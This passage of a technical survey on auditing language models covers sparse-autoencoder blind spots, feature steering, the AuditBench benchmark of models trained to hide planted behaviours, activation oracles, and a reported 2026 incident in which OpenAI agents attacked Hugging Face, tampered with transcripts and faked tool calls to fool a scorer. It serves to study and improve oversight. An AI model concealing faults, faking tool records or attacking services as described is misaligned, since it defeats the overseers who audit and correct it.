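
where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0.

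A sparse autoencoder can explain almost all of the variance in a model's activations and still miss what an auditor is looking for. Suppose she records an activation with two entries for each of 1,000 tokens. The first entry is 3 for half of the tokens and −3 for the rest. The second is 10 on the one token that triggers a backdoor and 0 on all the others. A sparse autoencoder that copies the first entry perfectly and always sets the second to 0 has an average squared error of 100/1,000, or 0.1. The total variance is about 9.1, so the sparse autoencoder explains 98.9% of it, even though none of its features responds to the trigger.

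No feature display shows the missing part, but the auditor can see how large it is. The error is 100 on the trigger token and 0 on every other token, so a list of the passages with the largest errors would put the one containing the trigger first. This works only if the auditor's text contains the trigger, and real errors are never this clearly separated. Still, such a list would be easy to add, and few displays offer one.

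Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that their sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may belong to no feature. Some of this is probably noise, but nobody knows how much. They also say their set of features is incomplete. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest set were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, so that sample gives an auditor no examples of them to read.

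Another measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ inside the model. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, and replacing $x$ with zeros would raise it to 10.0, the reconstruction causes 0.2/8.0, or 2.5%, of the increase that zeros would cause. This measure is more relevant because it ignores differences that the model doesn't use. But zeros greatly increase the loss of almost any model, so even a poor reconstruction can score well, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a rare trigger.

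Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also find the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active on one sample in 16 and others on one in about 300,000. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The known features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real model. In an easier version where all features were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9%. The bias towards common features is still a problem for auditors looking for a backdoor, which may be active on very few samples.

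For the same reason, an auditor who finds no feature for a behaviour can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, number of features, sparsity penalty or dataset.

### Removing or strengthening a feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher changes the feature while the model is running. If the feature has activation $a$ and direction $d$, she replaces the model's activation $x$ with

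$$x' = x + (a'-a)\,d .$$

Setting $a'$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it above $a$ strengthens it. The rest of $x$ stays as it was, including the part that the sparse autoencoder misses. The later layers then run as usual, and she compares the probability of some answer $y$ before and after:

$$\Delta = \ln p(y \mid x') - \ln p(y \mid x).$$

If removing the feature for user 4417 lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.60 to 0.15, $\Delta$ is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4.

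| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature changes the answer | The model depended on this direction for this input | Removing other features would have done the same |
| Removing it changes nothing | The model could manage without it here | A second feature took over, or the input lacked the trigger |
| Strengthening it produces the behaviour | The direction can cause the behaviour | The feature is never this strong in normal use |
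| Strengthening it changes nothing | This direction alone isn't enough here | It works only together with other features |

A comparison with random features helps with the first row. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes ten random sets of components, each equally large, and averages the effect. Reporting the range would also help, because if random removals change $\Delta$ by 0.2 on average but one changes it by 1.5, an effect of 1.4 is less impressive.

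The second row is the most likely to falsely reassure an auditor. If either of two features is enough to make the model approve the code, removing one at a time has no effect, and she might conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of redundancy as common in neural networks. Removing features in pairs would reveal it, but a token with 300 active features has 44,850 pairs to test.

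Strengthening features is popular because the results are vivid. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing them influenced what the model wrote. They warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. An auditor who makes a model lie by strengthening a feature still has to show that it lies without this intervention.

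A successful change is also weaker evidence when a program has searched for it. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, a program picks which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. Ordinary sparse autoencoders mostly scored 0.72 to 0.74, and those with completely random feature directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. With over 70,000 features to choose from, the program can usually find some combination that works.

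Researchers disagree about how often such searches mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping part of an activation along a direction found by search can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the change works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under this definition. They blame the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Either way, an auditor can reduce the risk by keeping $a'$ within the range the feature reaches on real text.

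A display can also include the results of such changes. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tested explanations of image features by using them to predict how new pictures would activate each feature. Strongly activating examples worked better than a written description, and adding weakly activating ones helped a lot. Adding pictures that show the effect of changing the feature improved accuracy further in seven of eight settings. Weakly activating examples alone couldn't separate two things that always occur together, such as snow and huskies, but changing the feature may show which one it represents.

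All of these tests are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception, and a party that wants to hide something can make explanations misleading.

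## Benchmarks in which AI agents do the auditing

People who have found a planted fault can't fairly test a second tool on the same model, because they already know the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an investigator agent, an AI agent that probes another model with a set of tools and reports what it finds. They can restart it as often as they like with no memory of earlier searches. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an investigator agent to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 language models with planted behaviours. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only send text to the model. Tools that read or change the model's activations helped on some models and seemed to hinder the agent on others.

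Sheshadri and colleagues write that three of four human teams in an earlier study found a model's hidden objective, and that in another study black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### Planting a behaviour and training the model to hide it

Each of the 56 models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work for Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

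The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this point, conversation-trained models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stronger version of this training, KTO, also penalized the original confessions. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment training.

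### How a run proceeds and what counts as success

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers tell it that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and ask it to identify that behaviour. In all 13 configurations, the investigator can chat with PRISM-4 and write instructions for it, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. It keeps a research log and writes a separate file for each behaviour it suspects. Each file should include the suspected trigger, quotations from PRISM-4, similar prompts that didn't produce the behaviour, and any remaining doubts. A human auditor could use the same template.

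The run ends after the agent has written 25,000 tokens. The agent then cuts its list to at most ten suspected behaviours, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares them with the planted one. The run counts as a success if any of them matches. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the experiment has 11,648 runs in total.

This scoring is generous, because a successful report can contain nine false findings. The agent's instructions encourage it to submit close to ten findings if the evidence allows, and anyone acting on the report would have to work out which one was right. Like the benchmark of 12 image triggers, AuditBench includes no fault-free models, so it can't measure false alarms, and the agent works from the premise that there is something to find. A useful baseline would be how often an agent could succeed by listing ten common faults, such as flattery and excessive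 agreement, without asking PRISM-4 anything.

In another respect, the scoring is too strict, because an agent gets no credit for reporting a real fault that nobody planted, and fails the run if it reports nothing else. The researchers found such a fault when they scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations. In 20.3% of them, PRISM-4 had continued past the end of its answer and made up the user's reply. A mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

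### Success with each tool

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of PRISM-4. With text completion, PRISM-4 continues a raw piece of text, such as "Dear", outside any conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of PRISM-4's answer and PRISM-4 continues from there. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 inputs and the agent receives all the results at once.

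| What the agent had in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three black-box tools, used singly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had held with PRISM-4 | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

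Much of the batch versions' lead may come from the number of answers they collect. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count what the tools return, so the agent can get 100 more answers from PRISM-4 while using almost none of its limit. Testing ordinary chat in batches would show how much the number of answers contributes, but the 13 configurations don't include it.

Text completion has a further advantage on the document-trained models. Its batch version succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. These models were trained on 40,000 documents about their own fault, so a few words of raw text may be enough to make them write something similar. A model with an accidental fault is unlikely to have been trained on such documents.

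The results also varied by behaviour, which the overall averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the one that defers to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. An auditor would want to use both approaches, ideally in separate investigations.

Five configurations use white-box tools. Two steer the audited model's activations while it writes, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The other three give the agent a list of active features, the logit lens's predictions from a middle layer, or the answers of an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the easiest kind to audit, these five raised the average success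 rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four averaged about 51%.

On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, white-box tools averaged about 34%, about the same as chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools did 3.5 points worse than chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points worse on conversation-trained ones. Differences this small could easily be chance, since each comparison includes only 224 chat-only runs. Averaged over all four kinds of model, the gains and losses from white-box tools almost cancel out.

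Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of the five. The logit lens and the features gave little benefit on any kind of model, and honesty steering was harmful overall. But no tool of any kind helped much on the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

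Tuning may also explain part of the gain on the easiest models. The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 models, all with the weaker concealment training, and six of these were among the 14 easiest.

### Asking a model about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions in plain English about activations. To use an oracle, a researcher runs the suspect model on some text and records its activations at a middle layer. She then writes a question for the oracle, preceded by a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a program adds the activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. If $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the recorded one, the result is

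$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The formula rescales the recorded activation $v_i$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h_i$. If $v_i$ has length 300 and $h_i$ has length 20, the program shrinks $v_i$ to length 20 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone they required. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took ten processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so an independent auditor could probably afford to train one.

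In one test, the suspect models gave users hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, the suspect models followed encoded instructions that they wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and used whichever did better on separate validation prompts. They wrote these questions knowing what kind of secret to ask about, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

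An oracle would be easy to add to an interactive display, because the user could select a few words and type a question about them. Its answers are harder to check than a feature's label, which comes with activating examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers, vague answers and answers whose faithfulness can't be verified among current problems. An oracle can also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. For example, if the text mentions a beard and the user asks whether the suspect model has inferred that the writer is a man, the oracle could answer yes because of the beard, even if the suspect model had not inferred this.

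It may also matter which model supplies the activations for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it to altered versions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on activations from either an original model or one that hides a word. An auditor who trained her oracle on the suspect model's activations should check for such blind spots.

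### From 1 run in 16 to 8

One of AuditBench's planted behaviours is skepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the model trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a list of features.

The researchers made the list by running the model on 50 fixed prompts, mostly questions about hidden goals, and taking the 50 most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features about grammar and formatting, then dropped tokens whose remaining features had no common theme. The final list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent followed these up by asking about AI policy until PRISM-4 showed its bias.

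With 8 successes in 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 28% to 72%. With 1 success in 16, it is 1% to 28%. A gap this large would be unusual if the features had no effect on the agent (p ≈ 0.016). But the researchers chose this case as an illustration from 672 model-tool pairs, and chance alone could produce up to about ten gaps this improbable among that many pairs. The case is still fairly convincing because the features' labels name the right subject and the agent used them to choose its questions.

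But other methods found this behaviour more often than the features did. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with either prefilling or text completion in batches. The difference between 8 and 15 successes is as strong statistically as the difference between 1 and 8. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, including the rule for dropping tokens without a common theme.

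None of the white-box tools helped find the favoritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when PRISM-4 had to write the user's messages in batches, it invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The features, logit lens and oracle probably failed because their 50 prompts never included the trigger.

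In AuditBench, the agent couldn't choose the text that the features came from, and the oracle answered the same default question every time. The agent could follow up a lead in chat but couldn't then check which features were active in that conversation. An interactive display could get around this limit, because its user can change the text. AuditBench's results with features and oracles are therefore better evidence about static reports than about interactive displays. A person with a good display might do better than the agent did, or might find the display confusing.

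### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the investigator

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would have pointed an investigator towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The second test probably overstates how useful the tools are, because a model that already knows the answer can recognize hints more easily.

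AuditBench suggests three causes, based on reading what the agents did. It didn't test people, so the consequences for an interface used by people are guesses, but each could be tested.

The agents often neglected good tools. When they could run text completions only one at a time, they didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. When they prefilled PRISM-4's response, they often used an opening it would probably have written anyway. With the batch versions, the agents didn't have to make these choices. People also neglect tools, such as LSTMVis's online demonstration. A display for auditors could run a varied batch of prompts beforehand and show the results when it opens, so auditors don't have to decide whether to use the tool.

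Noisy tools misled the agents. A model steered towards honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agents spent their time on these admissions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned PRISM-4 about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. A display could run the same tool on a sound model and show both results together. It could also hide another system's summary until the auditor has explored for a while, much as DECODE could hide its explanations.

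Some agents saw the right evidence but formed the wrong hypothesis. One model presents a program as a complete solution when it has only memorized the answers to the tests. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model's tone gets much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

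A better list of features wouldn't solve this problem, but a display could let the auditor go straight from a feature to a set of test prompts and vary them one detail at a time. For the programming feature, she might ask for a program that has to pass contradictory tests. To tell growing cheerfulness from flattery, she could plot the tone of each answer by its position in the conversation, both when there is something to praise and when there isn't. She would still have to think of these tests herself. People may be better at this than Claude Haiku 4.5, though the experiment with dog classifiers isn't encouraging.

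### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may be easier to find in a model's internals than faults that arise by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

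$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$, at the middle layer, and $N$ is 10,000. The researchers translated the average difference into tokens. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its tokens included "Culinary", although the web texts weren't chosen for any connection to cooking. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote made it produce text that resembled its training data.

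Minder and colleagues gave an investigator agent these tokens and samples of the steered text, and let it send each model five prompts. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the information correctly named the specifics for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

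The cause is probably overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do slightly better by representing cakes all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. When half the training data was ordinary text, no agent's average score was above the level for identifying the broad subject, although some of the models had also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

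In AuditBench, half of the conversation-trained models' training data was ordinary conversation, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixture for the document-trained models. This difference is consistent with white-box tools helping only on the document-trained models, though those models were also easier to audit by other means. The researchers acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise more diffusely, so even the modest gain from 40.2% to 46.9% may be optimistic for accidental faults.

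The same traces could help an auditor who suspects that someone added a behaviour late in training. She would need an earlier version of the model, though not necessarily the most recent one. Minder and colleagues found no significant loss when they compared some of their models with versions from before the chat training. But a developer who wanted to hide such a change could mix ordinary text into the training data.

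*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is. A tool's success rate on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of its success on another.

### Other investigators and other targets

An earlier agent benefited more from interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that searched for the hidden objective from the first human auditing study. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were important to its success. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and many agents working in parallel found it in 42%. Four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the parallel agents seem to have missed the same things or lost some findings when they combined their work. The agents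 also tended to fixate on their first ideas.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) gave AuditBench's investigator agent a different kind of tool, a set of extra weights that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. The agent did better with it than with any of the other white-box or black-box tools. An auditor needs white-box access to install the weights, but she gets a written statement that she can test in conversation rather than a display of features.

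White-box tools can also help an agent find one fault but hinder it in finding another of the same general type. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and counted each request to a white-box tool as two of the agent's limited turns. All three tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering lowered its recovery score for age bias by 0.21. For gender bias, one of the tools exposed less of the bias in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality. This is discouraging because a commercial model with a hidden bias would presumably chat well.

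In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an agent reads a conversation in which a model showed some behaviour and predicts whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Researchers get the correct answer by running the edit, so they can use behaviours that arose naturally instead of planting faults. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools didn't improve the predictions. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's investigator, made most of them, and a stronger agent may need less help from the tools. Predicting the effect of a given edit is also a narrower task than finding an unknown fault, and an auditor who has thought of the edit can run it herself.

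Few of these tests include models with nothing wrong with them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent worked together on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. The auditors identified all three and raised no false alarms about the other two. With only two such models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

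## What real audits and incident investigations have used

Investigators of real models and incidents have no known correct answers to check their findings against, so their reports can't give a success rate. The reports describe what the investigators looked at, which tools they used and what they checked by hand. Developers have examined the internals of some models before releasing them. The outside investigators who studied a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents worked from text instead, and there was far too much for anyone to read in full.

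### Internals in developers' release reports

Anthropic's main evidence that its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaves well is behavioural. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's most comprehensive alignment test as an automated behavioural audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The model's *System Card* (2026), the report that a developer publishes with a new model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

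The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A transcript alone might not show whether the model had misunderstood its limits or ignored them, and those problems need different fixes.

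These activations may not show that the model was "aware" of doing wrong. A feature for wrongdoing might be active just because the text describes something people usually condemn. An auditor could check by recording the same features while the model deletes files with the user's permission. If they were just as active then, they would be much weaker evidence of awareness.

Researchers can also change a model's internals to find out whether it behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited representations related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business gives the model before a conversation, but other results changed little.

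Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi remarks that the second explanation shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to measure how active these representations are on real misuse attempts. The post also notes that the intervention made the model talk less about being tested but, by some measures, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. The modest change in behaviour may therefore understate the problem.

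Anthropic used features to search training records for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the model's card, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. It flagged those that activated features for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception, evaluation awareness or distress above the 99th percentile. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts in groups and reportedly found two cases in which the model had cleaned up traces of what it had done.

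A percentile threshold always flags some transcripts, even if the model is harmless. If it applies to each transcript's strongest activation, each feature flags 1% of transcripts, and 20 unrelated features would together flag about 18%. The number of flags is therefore not evidence of a fault, and reviewers have to read the flagged transcripts to judge whether there is one. It isn't clear whether they used an interactive display to do this. The pipeline also searches only for concepts that someone has listed.

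*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, describes two other tools. The first uses directions for emotions, which the researchers found by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Strengthening positive emotions increased destructive actions and strengthening negative ones reduced them, so an auditor who searched only for anger would have missed the emotions that increased destructive actions.

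The second is an activation verbalizer, which works much like an activation oracle. Anthropic made it from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Its output may include made-up details, so the researchers treated a concept as solid evidence only if it appeared consistently across tokens. This helps against random errors, but neighboring tokens share most of their context, so the same error could appear at many of them.

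*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that the card's evaluators may agree because they share assumptions, since they come largely from the same family of models as Opus 4.8. The same concern applies to examining internals if a model from that family writes the descriptions of them.

### How three investigators handled 1,300 transcripts

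In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, sent two people to investigate, and Redwood Research sent one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' methods in unusual detail.

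The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They had no activations, and they couldn't try new prompts on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore delegated most of the work to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

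| Task | What programs and AI agents did | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether transcripts were missing | Traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | OpenAI repeated an earlier version with more messages |
| Find important behaviours | Searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour | Selected passages, mostly chosen by the AI agents, and a few random ones |
| Sort the messages by type | Matched patterns in the text | Samples from inside and outside each category |
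| Work out when each action happened | Estimated times between known ones | 20 times against OpenAI's exact records |
| Summarize the findings | Wrote well over a thousand pages | Spot checks |

The first task turned out to be essential. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack. They could find the writers of only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25%. It then ran a simple search for agents that had accessed the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

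In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agents found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right writer for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%. Still, the improvement is large, and without the check the investigators might have described a quarter of the attack as if it were the whole attack.

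The check worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. An auditor could similarly check a company's activating examples by comparing them with results from her own text.

### What the searches missed

In each of the 12 searches, GPT-5.6 Sol checked every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated them from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a report. The investigators didn't have time to take in much of the analysis from three of the searches.

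The investigators' results depended heavily on how they worded a search. In one search, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering. The classifier that sorted messages by project couldn't reliably tell tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scoring program, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

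A search for deception also missed one of the most worrying behaviours. Some agents had learned to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators noticed this in follow-up work and added a search for it, which found faked calls in 96 transcripts, about 7%. This search still missed some, including fakes by the agent that had started the board.

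All the fake calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful forgery would be harder to spot. The agents faked these calls to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. A viewer that displays a transcript perfectly can still mislead its user if the transcript is false. The investigators found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, so the written reasoning is somewhat more trustworthy than the record of commands in this case.

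The AI analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

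METR also couldn't rule out that the analysts lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its transcripts.

On the investigators' first visit, AI agents built something like a viewer, with tools that made the transcripts easier to navigate and marked key events. METR says little about these tools, so we can't tell how interactive they were or how much they helped. Redwood Research mentions in a summary that the published report has interactive figures, but those are for the report's readers.

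Coordinated views would have suited this work, because the investigators relied heavily on tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it. Selecting a message could have shown where it appeared in each of those agents' transcripts, along with the surrounding reasoning.

### Viewers for agent records

Several recent tools turn such records into diagrams. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents one for agents that fix software bugs. A program divides the record into steps and assigns each to a phase, such as locating the bug, changing the code or validating the change. The phase depends on context, so running the tests before a change counts as locating the bug, and running them afterwards counts as validation. The tool draws each distinct action as a node, with arrows showing the order of events. Clicking a node shows the agent's reasoning, its command and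 the result.

Across 3,973 runs, the average record has about three million characters, while the average diagram has 35 nodes and 50 arrows. The diagrams are smaller partly because a repeated action is drawn only once, which makes loops easy to see. But if the same command gave a suspicious result the fifth time, an auditor would notice only by opening the right tab on that node.

Jyu and colleagues compared Graphectory Viewer with a command-line viewer that shows the record as text. Five participants had ten minutes with each to answer five questions about a set of 25 runs. They got 2 of 25 answers right with the command-line viewer (8%) and 21 of 25 with Graphectory Viewer (84%).

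The gap is too large to dismiss, but two features of the study favored the new tool, Graphectory Viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they already knew the questions when they used Graphectory Viewer on the second set of runs. The questions also suited its display. For one, participants had to find a run with a passage of reasoning longer than 700 characters, and Graphectory Viewer uses larger arrowheads for longer reasoning. For another, they had to find a run with a command repeated at least 20 times. A short script could answer either question exactly. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order, the small sample and the choice of tasks. None of the questions was about whether an agent had done something it shouldn't have.

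*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user label how an agent's steps relate. If a test fails and the agent uses the result to plan a fix, the user can label the link between the two steps "informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the result, the label is "misinterpretation". The tool then colors the links by type, and the user can hide all but certain types, such as repetition or contradiction.

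These labels take a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers spent months labeling 14,000 pairs of steps from 120 runs. With as many pairs per run, the 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident would contain about 150,000 pairs, and those transcripts were probably much longer. The labels also mainly describe whether the steps fit together, so an agent that planned an attack, carried it out and learned from the result could get mostly "productive" links.

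Five researchers tried TraceView and rated it in a survey. Their median rating for its efficiency compared with raw logs was 5 out of 5. For whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, the median was 4, though one participant gave it a 1. Sajadi and colleagues wanted feedback on the design and didn't measure whether the participants understood a run correctly.

*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws the diagram while an AI agent does scientific research. The agent reports each finished task to a second agent, the monitor, which adds a node and connects it to the earlier tasks it depends on. The program adds to its record but never edits old entries, which is a good property for an audit file.

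Five experts used the tool on seven research projects and judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 connections in its diagrams to be correct. Of the three studies, only this one measured whether the diagrams matched the work. Most mistakes were missing or wrong connections. For instance, after a long run, the monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so two independent analyses looked like a sequence.

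The experts rated the tool's usability 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for reading the conversations, logs and code directly. The second figure is a little doubtful because it includes a rating of 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1.

Graph of Trace depends on the working agent to report what it has done. Gao and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported late, though they usually caught up in the next report. An agent could hide a task by leaving it out of its reports, and the diagram would still look complete. For an audit, the monitor would need to read the commands from the computer that ran them, and the faked tool calls at OpenAI show that this would have to be a computer the agent couldn't alter.

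### Hundreds of answers in one picture

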